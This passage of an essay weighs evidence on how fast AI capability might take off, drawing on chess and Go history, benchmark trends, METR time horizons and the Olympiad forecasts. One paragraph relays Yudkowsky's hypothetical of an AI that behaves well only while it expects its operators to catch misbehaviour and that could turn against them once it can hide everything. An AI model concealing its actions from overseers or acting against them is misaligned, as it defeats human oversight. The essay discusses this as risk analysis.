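Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently general method could do that. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most real problems need combinations of tools, often so complicated that managing the complexity becomes the main difficulty. He granted that whoever found the last tool needed for AGI might gain an enormous advantage if the rest of the work were easy. He did not think it would be, but said that neither view could be clearly proved wrong.

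He also thought that people who updated on AlphaGo Zero were counting evidence selectively. A large terrorist attack is weak evidence that such attacks are becoming more frequent, but each day without one is weak evidence of the opposite, and over a long period the two may cancel out. Similarly, he expected someone to find a powerful new tool from time to time, so he learned little when someone did.

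One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool. Earlier programs had tried to capture the structure of Go with complicated combinations of parts, as Hanson would expect, and DeepMind improved on them by removing parts. Another reader saw AlphaGo Zero as part of a pattern, because neural networks had already had similar success with images and Atari games. These objections seem right to me, but limited.

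 They do not show that the simplification extends to every skill, since a trained AlphaGo Zero could play Go and nothing else.

### What would change their minds

Hanson named two kinds of evidence: the actual complexity of the strongest and broadest systems, once they existed, and a formal dataset of software projects with the cost, value and breadth of each innovation. He would take foom more seriously if some class of AI programs showed larger and more general jumps than other software. A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view gave a similar test, which was whether AI systems gained ability over a long period without becoming more complex.

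Yudkowsky asked his opponents to write down the assumption they now needed. They could say that Go is a closed system and the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn. But people learn those facts from each other within a lifetime, and AlphaGo Zero covered centuries of human learning about Go in three days. If safety depends on AI being unable to absorb the same facts quickly, he wanted people to watch for evidence that it can. He did not name a finding that would move him towards Hanson's view. A reader suggested that one would be performance hardly improving even though researchers worked hard on networks that redesign themselves.

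Hanson predicted that AI able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, would come well before AI able to use ordinary human writing. Language models have since learned from ordinary writing with a fairly simple general method, which counts heavily against his view. Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, but language models matured in a very large industry. A simple method can evidently absorb broad knowledge, but this does not mean that one group will have the method to itself.

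### The argument from diminishing returns

Game records also appear in arguments against a hard takeoff. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses them to question whether self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require intelligence to grow extremely fast. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in seven and a half months and reaches a thousand times its original level in under eighteen months.

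Thorstad, a philosopher, gives five reasons for doubt, and the one that draws on games goes like this:

1. The computing power used for chess and Go grew exponentially.
2. Playing strength, measured in Elo points, grew only linearly.
3. Protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs followed the same pattern.
4. Intelligence therefore probably grows much more slowly than computing power.
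5. For intelligence to grow exponentially, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially.

He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which he expects most readers to find implausible.

The first two premises fit the chess record well, but the conclusion has the same weakness as Felten's, since a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites critics to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and chess has one that is more useful here than odds. *Estimating Idea Production* converts a gain of ΔE rating points in the chess engine Stockfish into an improvement in software efficiency:

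efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 143)

By this formula, about 99 points are equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, although its rating rose roughly in a straight line. Efficiency is not intelligence either, but it matters for a takeoff because a company can use the computing it saves to run more AI.

More computing power also helps research in a way that it does not help chess. A chess program can use it only to choose a better move in the same game, and each further improvement takes more computing power. An AI that can do research could use it to run copies of itself on different problems. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, replies to Thorstad and other sceptics. In a discussion of the paper, Kirk-Giannini and a critic disagreed about how much the copies would add. The critic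 argued that each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, while copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less talented ones. The critic agreed that the first few copies would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, because copies making up a company's entire staff would share the same blind spots and suffer from groupthink.

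Linear rating gains can also have more than linear effects. A chess program that started 400 points below the world champion and gained 57 points a year, the long-run rate on the Swedish list, would raise its expected score against the champion from 9% to 91% in fourteen years. At the 200 points a year that Go programs gained before AlphaGo, the same change would take four years. Rating gains of the same size before or after this period would hardly affect the score, because the program would lose nearly every game before it and win nearly every game after it.

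AI would not need to be thousands of times more intelligent than people to be dangerous. *Rebooting the Singularity* argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying as the strong one and much easier to defend. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's most extreme growth curves, but a weaker reason to expect a takeoff that lasts years.

### How games differ from general AI

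A Go program is given the complete rules and can play itself millions of times, and every game ends with a definite result. Nobody can practise running a company or testing a drug that way. How fast AlphaGo Zero improved is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will improve at most kinds of work, which weakens the case for a hard takeoff. Programming and mathematics are closer to Go, because a computer can run the code or check the proof. Much of AI research also consists of experiments on computers, though large ones are slow and expensive. If AI research turned out to be one of the fields more like Go, AI could improve at it quickly before learning much about the rest of the world.

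Go also has a single measure of success, while general ability consists of many skills. If these skills improve separately, their jumps will average out, as Hanson expects, and the total will rise smoothly. But if they depend on the same underlying ability, one discovery could improve them all at once. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence for a shared ability, because natural selection shaped people's brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains can also design nuclear power plants. DeepMind's Atari program is weaker evidence of the same kind, since one unmodified method learned dozens of games.

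Unlike a mediocre Go program, which is worth very little, a mediocre general AI could do a lot of paid work. Its developers would have customers long before it reached human level, so weaker systems would affect the world earlier and attract the investment that Christiano thinks makes progress smooth. This difference favours a soft takeoff, but less so if the investment arrives all at once. Yudkowsky expects a company to spend vastly more on scaling up a system after one exciting result, and the slightly worse system before it may not have attracted any such investment.

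Games also limit what skill can achieve. A commenter on *Why I'm Sceptical of Foom* asks whether any chess program could beat an average player who starts with one or two extra queens. At some handicap, no amount of skill is enough. The real world has physical limits too, but a more capable side can invent new tools there, while a chess player has a fixed set of pieces. Superhuman play may therefore understate how much an advantage in general ability would be worth.

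The most important difference is that no chess or Go program designs better programs. AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop came closest, but it improved the program's play, not its method of learning, and DeepMind's researchers still had to design the next version. People who expect a hard takeoff usually assume that AI will take over that design work, so a smooth record in games is weak evidence against their view.

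### When AI improves AI

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work out under what conditions such a loop would speed up. They assume that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Better software then lets the same hardware do more research, which leads to better software, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

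They illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

- If the next doubling needs six papers, the two AIs take three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, four AIs take four and a half months. Progress slows down.
- If the next doubling needs only three papers, the two AIs take a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If nothing interrupted the pattern, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months.

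In reality, physical limits would stop the second process at some point, but nobody knows how far above human level that would be.

Eth and Davidson express the condition with a number *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *S* is software capability and *R* is total research effort, then

S ∝ R^r

Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*:

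dR/dt = k R^r

Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Growth is therefore exponential when *r* is 1, while doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

Software could improve in small, regular steps, as chess programs mostly did, and still produce a hard takeoff if *r* were above 1. Progress could also be fast with *r* below 1. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

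Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. *Estimating Idea Production* does this both by fitting a statistical model and by dividing one growth rate by the other. The last column below applies the formula to the fitted values.

| Field | *r* from fitted model | *r* from dividing growth rates | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
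|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 2.4 | 16% longer |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.08 | 1.51 | 5% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 1.45 | 19% shorter |
| Learning by trial and error from limited data | 1.58 | 1.66 | 23% shorter |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.54 | 4.17 | 39% shorter |

All these estimates are very uncertain. For computer vision, *r* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. But chess is the only case where the two methods put *r* on opposite sides of 1. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take 21 months with the lower chess estimate and just under three months with the higher one.

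*Estimating Idea Production* treats the lower figure as more reliable, because dividing growth rates works only under conditions that Stockfish does not meet. Kirk-Giannini prefers dividing growth rates, which depends less on the choice of model. Even the lower figure is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it would be weak evidence that progress must slow down.

The main problem is deciding what to count as research effort, and a better statistical method would not solve it. For Stockfish, the researchers counted the tests that developers ran on new versions each day. Those tests use computing power, but Eth and Davidson ask what happens when research labour grows and computing power does not. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the tests are partly a result of progress rather than a cause of it. Counting people instead would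 mean choosing between those working on leading chess engines and those working on game programs in general. The first group may have grown much faster, and the choice would change *r*.

Go provides even less evidence. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's estimate that, over a short period, the computing needed to train a Go program to a given level halved every four months. This implies an *r* above 1 only if total research effort took more than four months to double, but effort on Go was rising steeply at the time.

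Eth and Davidson give chess little weight because its programs did not depend on deep learning, the method behind current AI. This reason applies only partly to their data, because Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions since 2020. Their best guess for AI software is an *r* between about 1 and 4, after allowing for gains that the efficiency figures leave out, such as new abilities.

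The loop could also stall for lack of computing power. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not speed up, the whole process is only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be large experiments or the training of each new system. Eth and Davidson reply that better software lets experiments use less computing power, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. Jones's results on small Hex boards support this reply, but Hex is much simpler than the problems an automated researcher would face.

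### Almost the same technology, almost none of the impact

Even if AI's abilities grew smoothly, its effects on the world might not. Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to have nearly as much impact as the one that follows it. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that a system with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. A small improvement in technology can produce a large gain in ability, and a small gain in ability can produce a large change in impact.

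His main example is the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the environment. He also suggests that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. For AI, he imagines a system that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would behave well because it would expect them to catch any misbehavior. A slightly better system that could hide everything might act against them.

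DeepMind's tests allow a rough check of this claim in Go. On a single machine, AlphaGo without its value network was rated 2,416, which gave it half of the complete program's lead over Crazy Stone. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, counting the informal ones, so his rating on the same scale was about 2,900. Despite having half the gain in strength, the version without the value network would have scored about 6% against him and would almost certainly have lost the match that made AlphaGo famous.

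The effect is so abrupt because a match has one winner. In most markets, a worse product can still sell at a lower price or to less demanding customers. Christiano argues that if an AI able to take over the world is worth building, a somewhat weaker one would have been worth building six months earlier for the profits alone. A conflict between an AI and its operators would be more like a match. AI's economic effects could therefore grow gradually even if its ability to seize control appeared suddenly.

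Christiano does not think chimpanzees are a good guide to AI, because evolution did not select them for usefulness. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects general ability to appear early in a weak form and improve from there. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

Go is a counterexample to part of Christiano's answer. Programmers had been trying to make Go programs stronger for 47 years when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and the programs' strength still jumped. Working directly on an ability is therefore not enough to make it improve smoothly. Christiano's argument also requires many well-funded competitors, which Go never had.

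## Whether general-purpose models have improved smoothly

Unlike Go, general-purpose AI has well-funded competitors. They sell language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, reason and code. If Christiano is right about crowded fields, each new leading model should be only slightly ahead of the trend.

### Language models at the chessboard

Language models can also play chess, so they can be compared directly with engines. A tester describes the position in text and the model replies with a move, without help from an engine. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports on an early attempt, in which a version of GPT-2 trained on chess games lost every game against the weakest setting of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves.

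In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Carlini, an AI researcher who plays chess casually, connected it to the chess site Lichess and found it could beat him. One estimate put its rating at about 1,750, the level of a decent club player. Yet the chat models released before and after it played very badly. In 2024 Saplin had a range of these chat models play 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random, and none of them won a game.

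Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, relays the blogger Dynomight's theory that the 2023 model plays well because it continues whatever text it receives, and a good move is a natural way to continue a list of moves. Presenting the same task as a conversation makes the moves much worse, so a chat model may be capable of better chess than it usually plays.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers about 130 models and settings, with engines of known strength as anchors. A player that moves at random has a rating of 400 on this scale.

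| Released | Model | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 6 | 204 |
| September 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1,643 | 118 |
| November 2024 | GPT-4o | −53 | 211 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 253 | 295 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1,334 | 27 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1,963 | 51 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,178 | 18 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2,243 | 13 |

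This record is far from smooth. The best rating rose by over 1,600 points in six months of 2023, and no later model beat it for two years. If we leave out the 2023 model, the best rating rose by about 130 points a year from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and then by 1,081 points in two months with o3. That puts o3 about eight years ahead of the earlier trend, just short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But a two-year trend among programs that play worse than chance is a poor baseline, and if we count the 2023 model, o3 did not set a record.

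OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 reasoning models with 29 others in games against an opponent that moved at random. The reasoning models won 45% of their games on average and the others won 0.7%. The others lost most of their games by failing to follow the instructions or choose a legal move.

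Small improvements in reliability can cause a large jump in results, because a game consists of many moves. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, GPT-4's first attempt at a move is legal 86.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% for o3. At those rates, the chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal attempt is 0.4% for GPT-4 (0.869⁴⁰) and 73% for o3 (0.992⁴⁰). Blunders compound in the same way. A model that gets steadily more reliable at each move will seem useless for a long time and then become competent quite suddenly.

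Ratings also depend heavily on how much a model reasons. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at its medium setting and 1,963 at its high setting, which costs about eight times as much per game. In the history of chess engines, an eightfold increase in computing power went with a gain of only about 220 points.

Progress at the top has slowed since early 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon costs less than a tenth as much per game as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its 65-point lead is well within the margin of error. Google's models also had the top chess ratings on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform for contests between models, by February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had won the platform's first chess exhibition in August 2025 (Chessdom), but Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the later ratings (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

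Individual ratings are not very reliable. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201, close to the leaderboard's figure, but it rates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071, almost 500 points higher than the leaderboard does. On the paper's scale, the median grandmaster is rated 2,730, so the best general-purpose models play like strong club players and would lose nearly every game to a grandmaster.

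Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN, a small language model that can read the internal signals of a chess network from the Leela project. In each round of training, QUEEN analysed the positions that its candidate moves led to, combined those analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and learned from the result. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 in seven rounds, despite one fall of 105 points. When the researchers replaced the chess network with a written description of the board, the starting rating dropped to 514, the rating of a model that loses every game. QUEEN is therefore weak evidence about what general-purpose models can do unaided.

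In one year, general-purpose models went from playing chess worse than chance to roughly the level that dedicated chess programs took three decades to reach. The general-purpose models had advantages, including centuries of written chess knowledge and far more computing power. AI companies also don't make money from chess, so it is the kind of neglected skill in which Christiano expects jumps.

### One scale for many tests

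For abilities that companies do compete on, the research group Epoch AI compiles the broadest record, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). No single benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to put different tests on one scale, using an index of mathematical ability as the example. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

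P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The formula is much like Elo's, with questions as the opponents. Fitting it to all the results gives an ability estimate for every model, even for models that never took the same test. The general index uses a similar method, with an arbitrary scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

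Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among models without reasoning, and has risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024. The shift between these two trends is the closest thing to a jump. On the earlier trend, the best score in mid-December 2024 would have been about 134.3, but OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, about 1.3 years ahead of that trend. Since then, no record-setting model has scored more than 1.7 points above the new trend, or about six weeks of progress.

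On this evidence, the arrival of reasoning models brought a modest jump, small compared with AlphaGo's, followed by a much faster trend. Smaller jumps could go undetected in the index, because the 90% confidence interval for a recent leader, Claude Fable 5, is over six points wide. The best score also fell slightly below the trend line in the summer of 2026, when no model beat Fable 5's June score before Epoch AI's data ended on 1 September.

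An average can also rise smoothly while one of the skills it covers jumps up and down. The next table compares the index with the chess ratings of some OpenAI models.

| Model | Released | Epoch index | Chess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 1,334 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 1,430 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 1,072 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 378 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 1,587 |

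GPT-5.5 was much more capable overall than GPT-5.1 but about a thousand points worse at chess. Hanson's argument about breadth predicts this pattern, in which jumps in separate skills largely cancel out in the total.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added more data and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data but forecasts badly.

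Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. The best overall fit was two straight lines, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Whether progress changed pace once or is still speeding up is the more important question for takeoff, but we can't tell from this test because several other accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well.

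The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, followed a single straight line. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies can train models on such tasks by trial and error, much as AlphaGo Zero trained on finished games. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend could easily go undetected.

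The date of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and estimates that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Some readers suspect that companies were already using similar training in models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others doubt the measurements because testers keep designing new benchmarks around tasks the latest models can almost do.

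### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure measures the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, and GPT-5 usually finished them much faster.

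The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that it had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought that a large increase in trial-and-error training might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. That didn't happen, and he saw no very large jumps, although several companies had trained models much bigger than GPT-4 by then.

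The next surprise was that progress was faster than forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

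AI Impacts' method makes this jump look smaller than it felt. Going from five to 12 hours is about one and a quarter doublings, which would take 170 days at the 2025 pace. The two models came out about 73 days apart, so Opus 4.6 was roughly three months ahead of the 2025 trend, or six months ahead of the slower historical one. Cotra also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

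That uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its test in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. By May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, and METR could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend capability advancement", but they don't rule out a jump, because the test did not find the model's limit. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers.

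The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement to include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued on checkable tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

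Epoch AI found a similar gap when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from its staff. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of the general index.

### Why single benchmarks seem to jump

Progress often looks far more dramatic on individual benchmarks. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, but the best AI models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

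Scores like these have a floor and a ceiling, so even steady improvement produces an S-curve. Suppose all questions are equally hard, a model's ability (θ in Epoch AI's formula) rises by one unit every quarter, and *a* equals 1.

| Quarter | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% | |
| 2 | −3 | 5% | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 12% | 7 |
| 4 | −1 | 27% | 15 |
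| 5 | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 6 | 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 8 | 3 | 95% | 7 |

The model's score nearly doubles in the fifth quarter, even though nothing special happens to the model then. Designers also try to make new benchmarks too hard for current models, so published scores usually begin at the flat bottom of the curve.

This explains the shape of the rise, but not its speed. If we convert the scores to odds and then to Elo points, models gained about 1,150 points on FrontierMath in 14 months and at least 1,000 on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months. Chess engines took about 20 years to gain that much. The comparison is loose, because the questions vary in difficulty and the FrontierMath figures come from two versions of the test. Scores also depend on the test setup. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 percentage points more than with the standard setup.

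The opposite problem arises when a smooth measure has no clear connection to anything useful. In the discussion that followed *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Gwern replied that a small improvement in prediction had turned a toy into something people wanted, and that nobody could have worked out from perplexity when a model would become useful.

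Gwern also argued that a long trend consists of many S-curves, each from a different method. When one method stops producing gains, the trend continues only if somebody finds another. Go programs based on Monte Carlo search had stalled before AlphaGo, and language models might have slowed in 2024 if reasoning had not worked. I think this is a good reason not to treat a straight line as a law, although extrapolating the line would still have given good forecasts in both years after reasoning models appeared.

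Christiano replied that he would happily forecast things people do care about, such as revenue or the number of jobs AI does, and that Yudkowsky should name a different measure if he thought those were wrong. They eventually found one in mathematics.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students in which roughly the top twelfth win gold medals. In 2021 Christiano drew fairly straight lines through the results of theorem-proving programs. He guessed that in five years they would solve about a tenth of the problems of the kinds he considered, and put the chance that a program would win gold by the end of 2025 below 4%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. He suspected that theorem proving lacked one key idea, as Go programs had before researchers combined neural networks with tree search.

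Christiano published final terms in February 2022. After looking at old problems and medal thresholds, he had doubled his estimate for gold to 8%. He kept his estimate at 4% for an AI that could solve the hardest problem in the contest. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the contest's time limits. An existing challenge also required developers to publish their AI, but Christiano's terms did not.

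In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, and needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had scored 35, the threshold for gold, within the time limits. Both solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky's forecast about the medal was therefore more accurate, while Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up.

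Yudkowsky's final probability for a gold medal was at least twice Christiano's. Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, the amount for a factor of two. He had also written that it might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on the slow growth of models. Alexander had advised readers to update only a little towards Yudkowsky.

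The result shows that mathematical ability improved faster than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show that it jumped. DeepMind had missed gold by one point the year before, and Christiano had said that a silver medal would not surprise him. Two rival companies also reached the same score in the same week, as his theory predicts for a crowded field. AlphaGo, by contrast, had no close competitor.

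### AI that speeds up AI research

Smooth progress so far would be much less reassuring if AI had begun to speed up its own development. By late 2026 several companies had published evidence about this, and it is mixed.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in recent gains.

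Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady. Eth and Davidson's condition for an accelerating loop depends on which of these effects is stronger, and an index can rise in a straight line even when AI is contributing a lot. I still give the October report more weight than the interview because the report includes measurements.

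According to Globaia, METR's assessment of 5 November found a larger effect at Anthropic, estimating that AI had roughly doubled the pace of the company's progress. METR published the assessment with heavy redactions and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If progress had doubled in pace across the industry, Epoch AI's index should eventually rise by nearly 30 points a year, other things being equal. The index's published trend ends too early to show whether this is happening.

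The amount of code produced is a poor substitute for such an estimate. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has analysed Anthropic's reported increase in code, and the discussion of that analysis makes the same bottleneck argument as Thorstad. If researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, even instant coding would only double the research they finish. They might write far more than twice as much code, but much of it would test extra ideas that turn out not to work.

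OpenAI's figures of 18 November come closer to measuring research itself. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

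The success rate doubled in seven months, but rates between a quarter and a half lie on the steep part of the S-curve, where steady progress looks fastest. The doubling also doesn't necessarily mean that research became twice as fast. If these tasks were all of a researcher's work, and the successful ones took no human time, the possible speed-up would have risen from 1.3 times in March to about 1.9 times in October. The real gain is presumably smaller, since someone has to choose the tasks, check the results and redo the 54% that failed.
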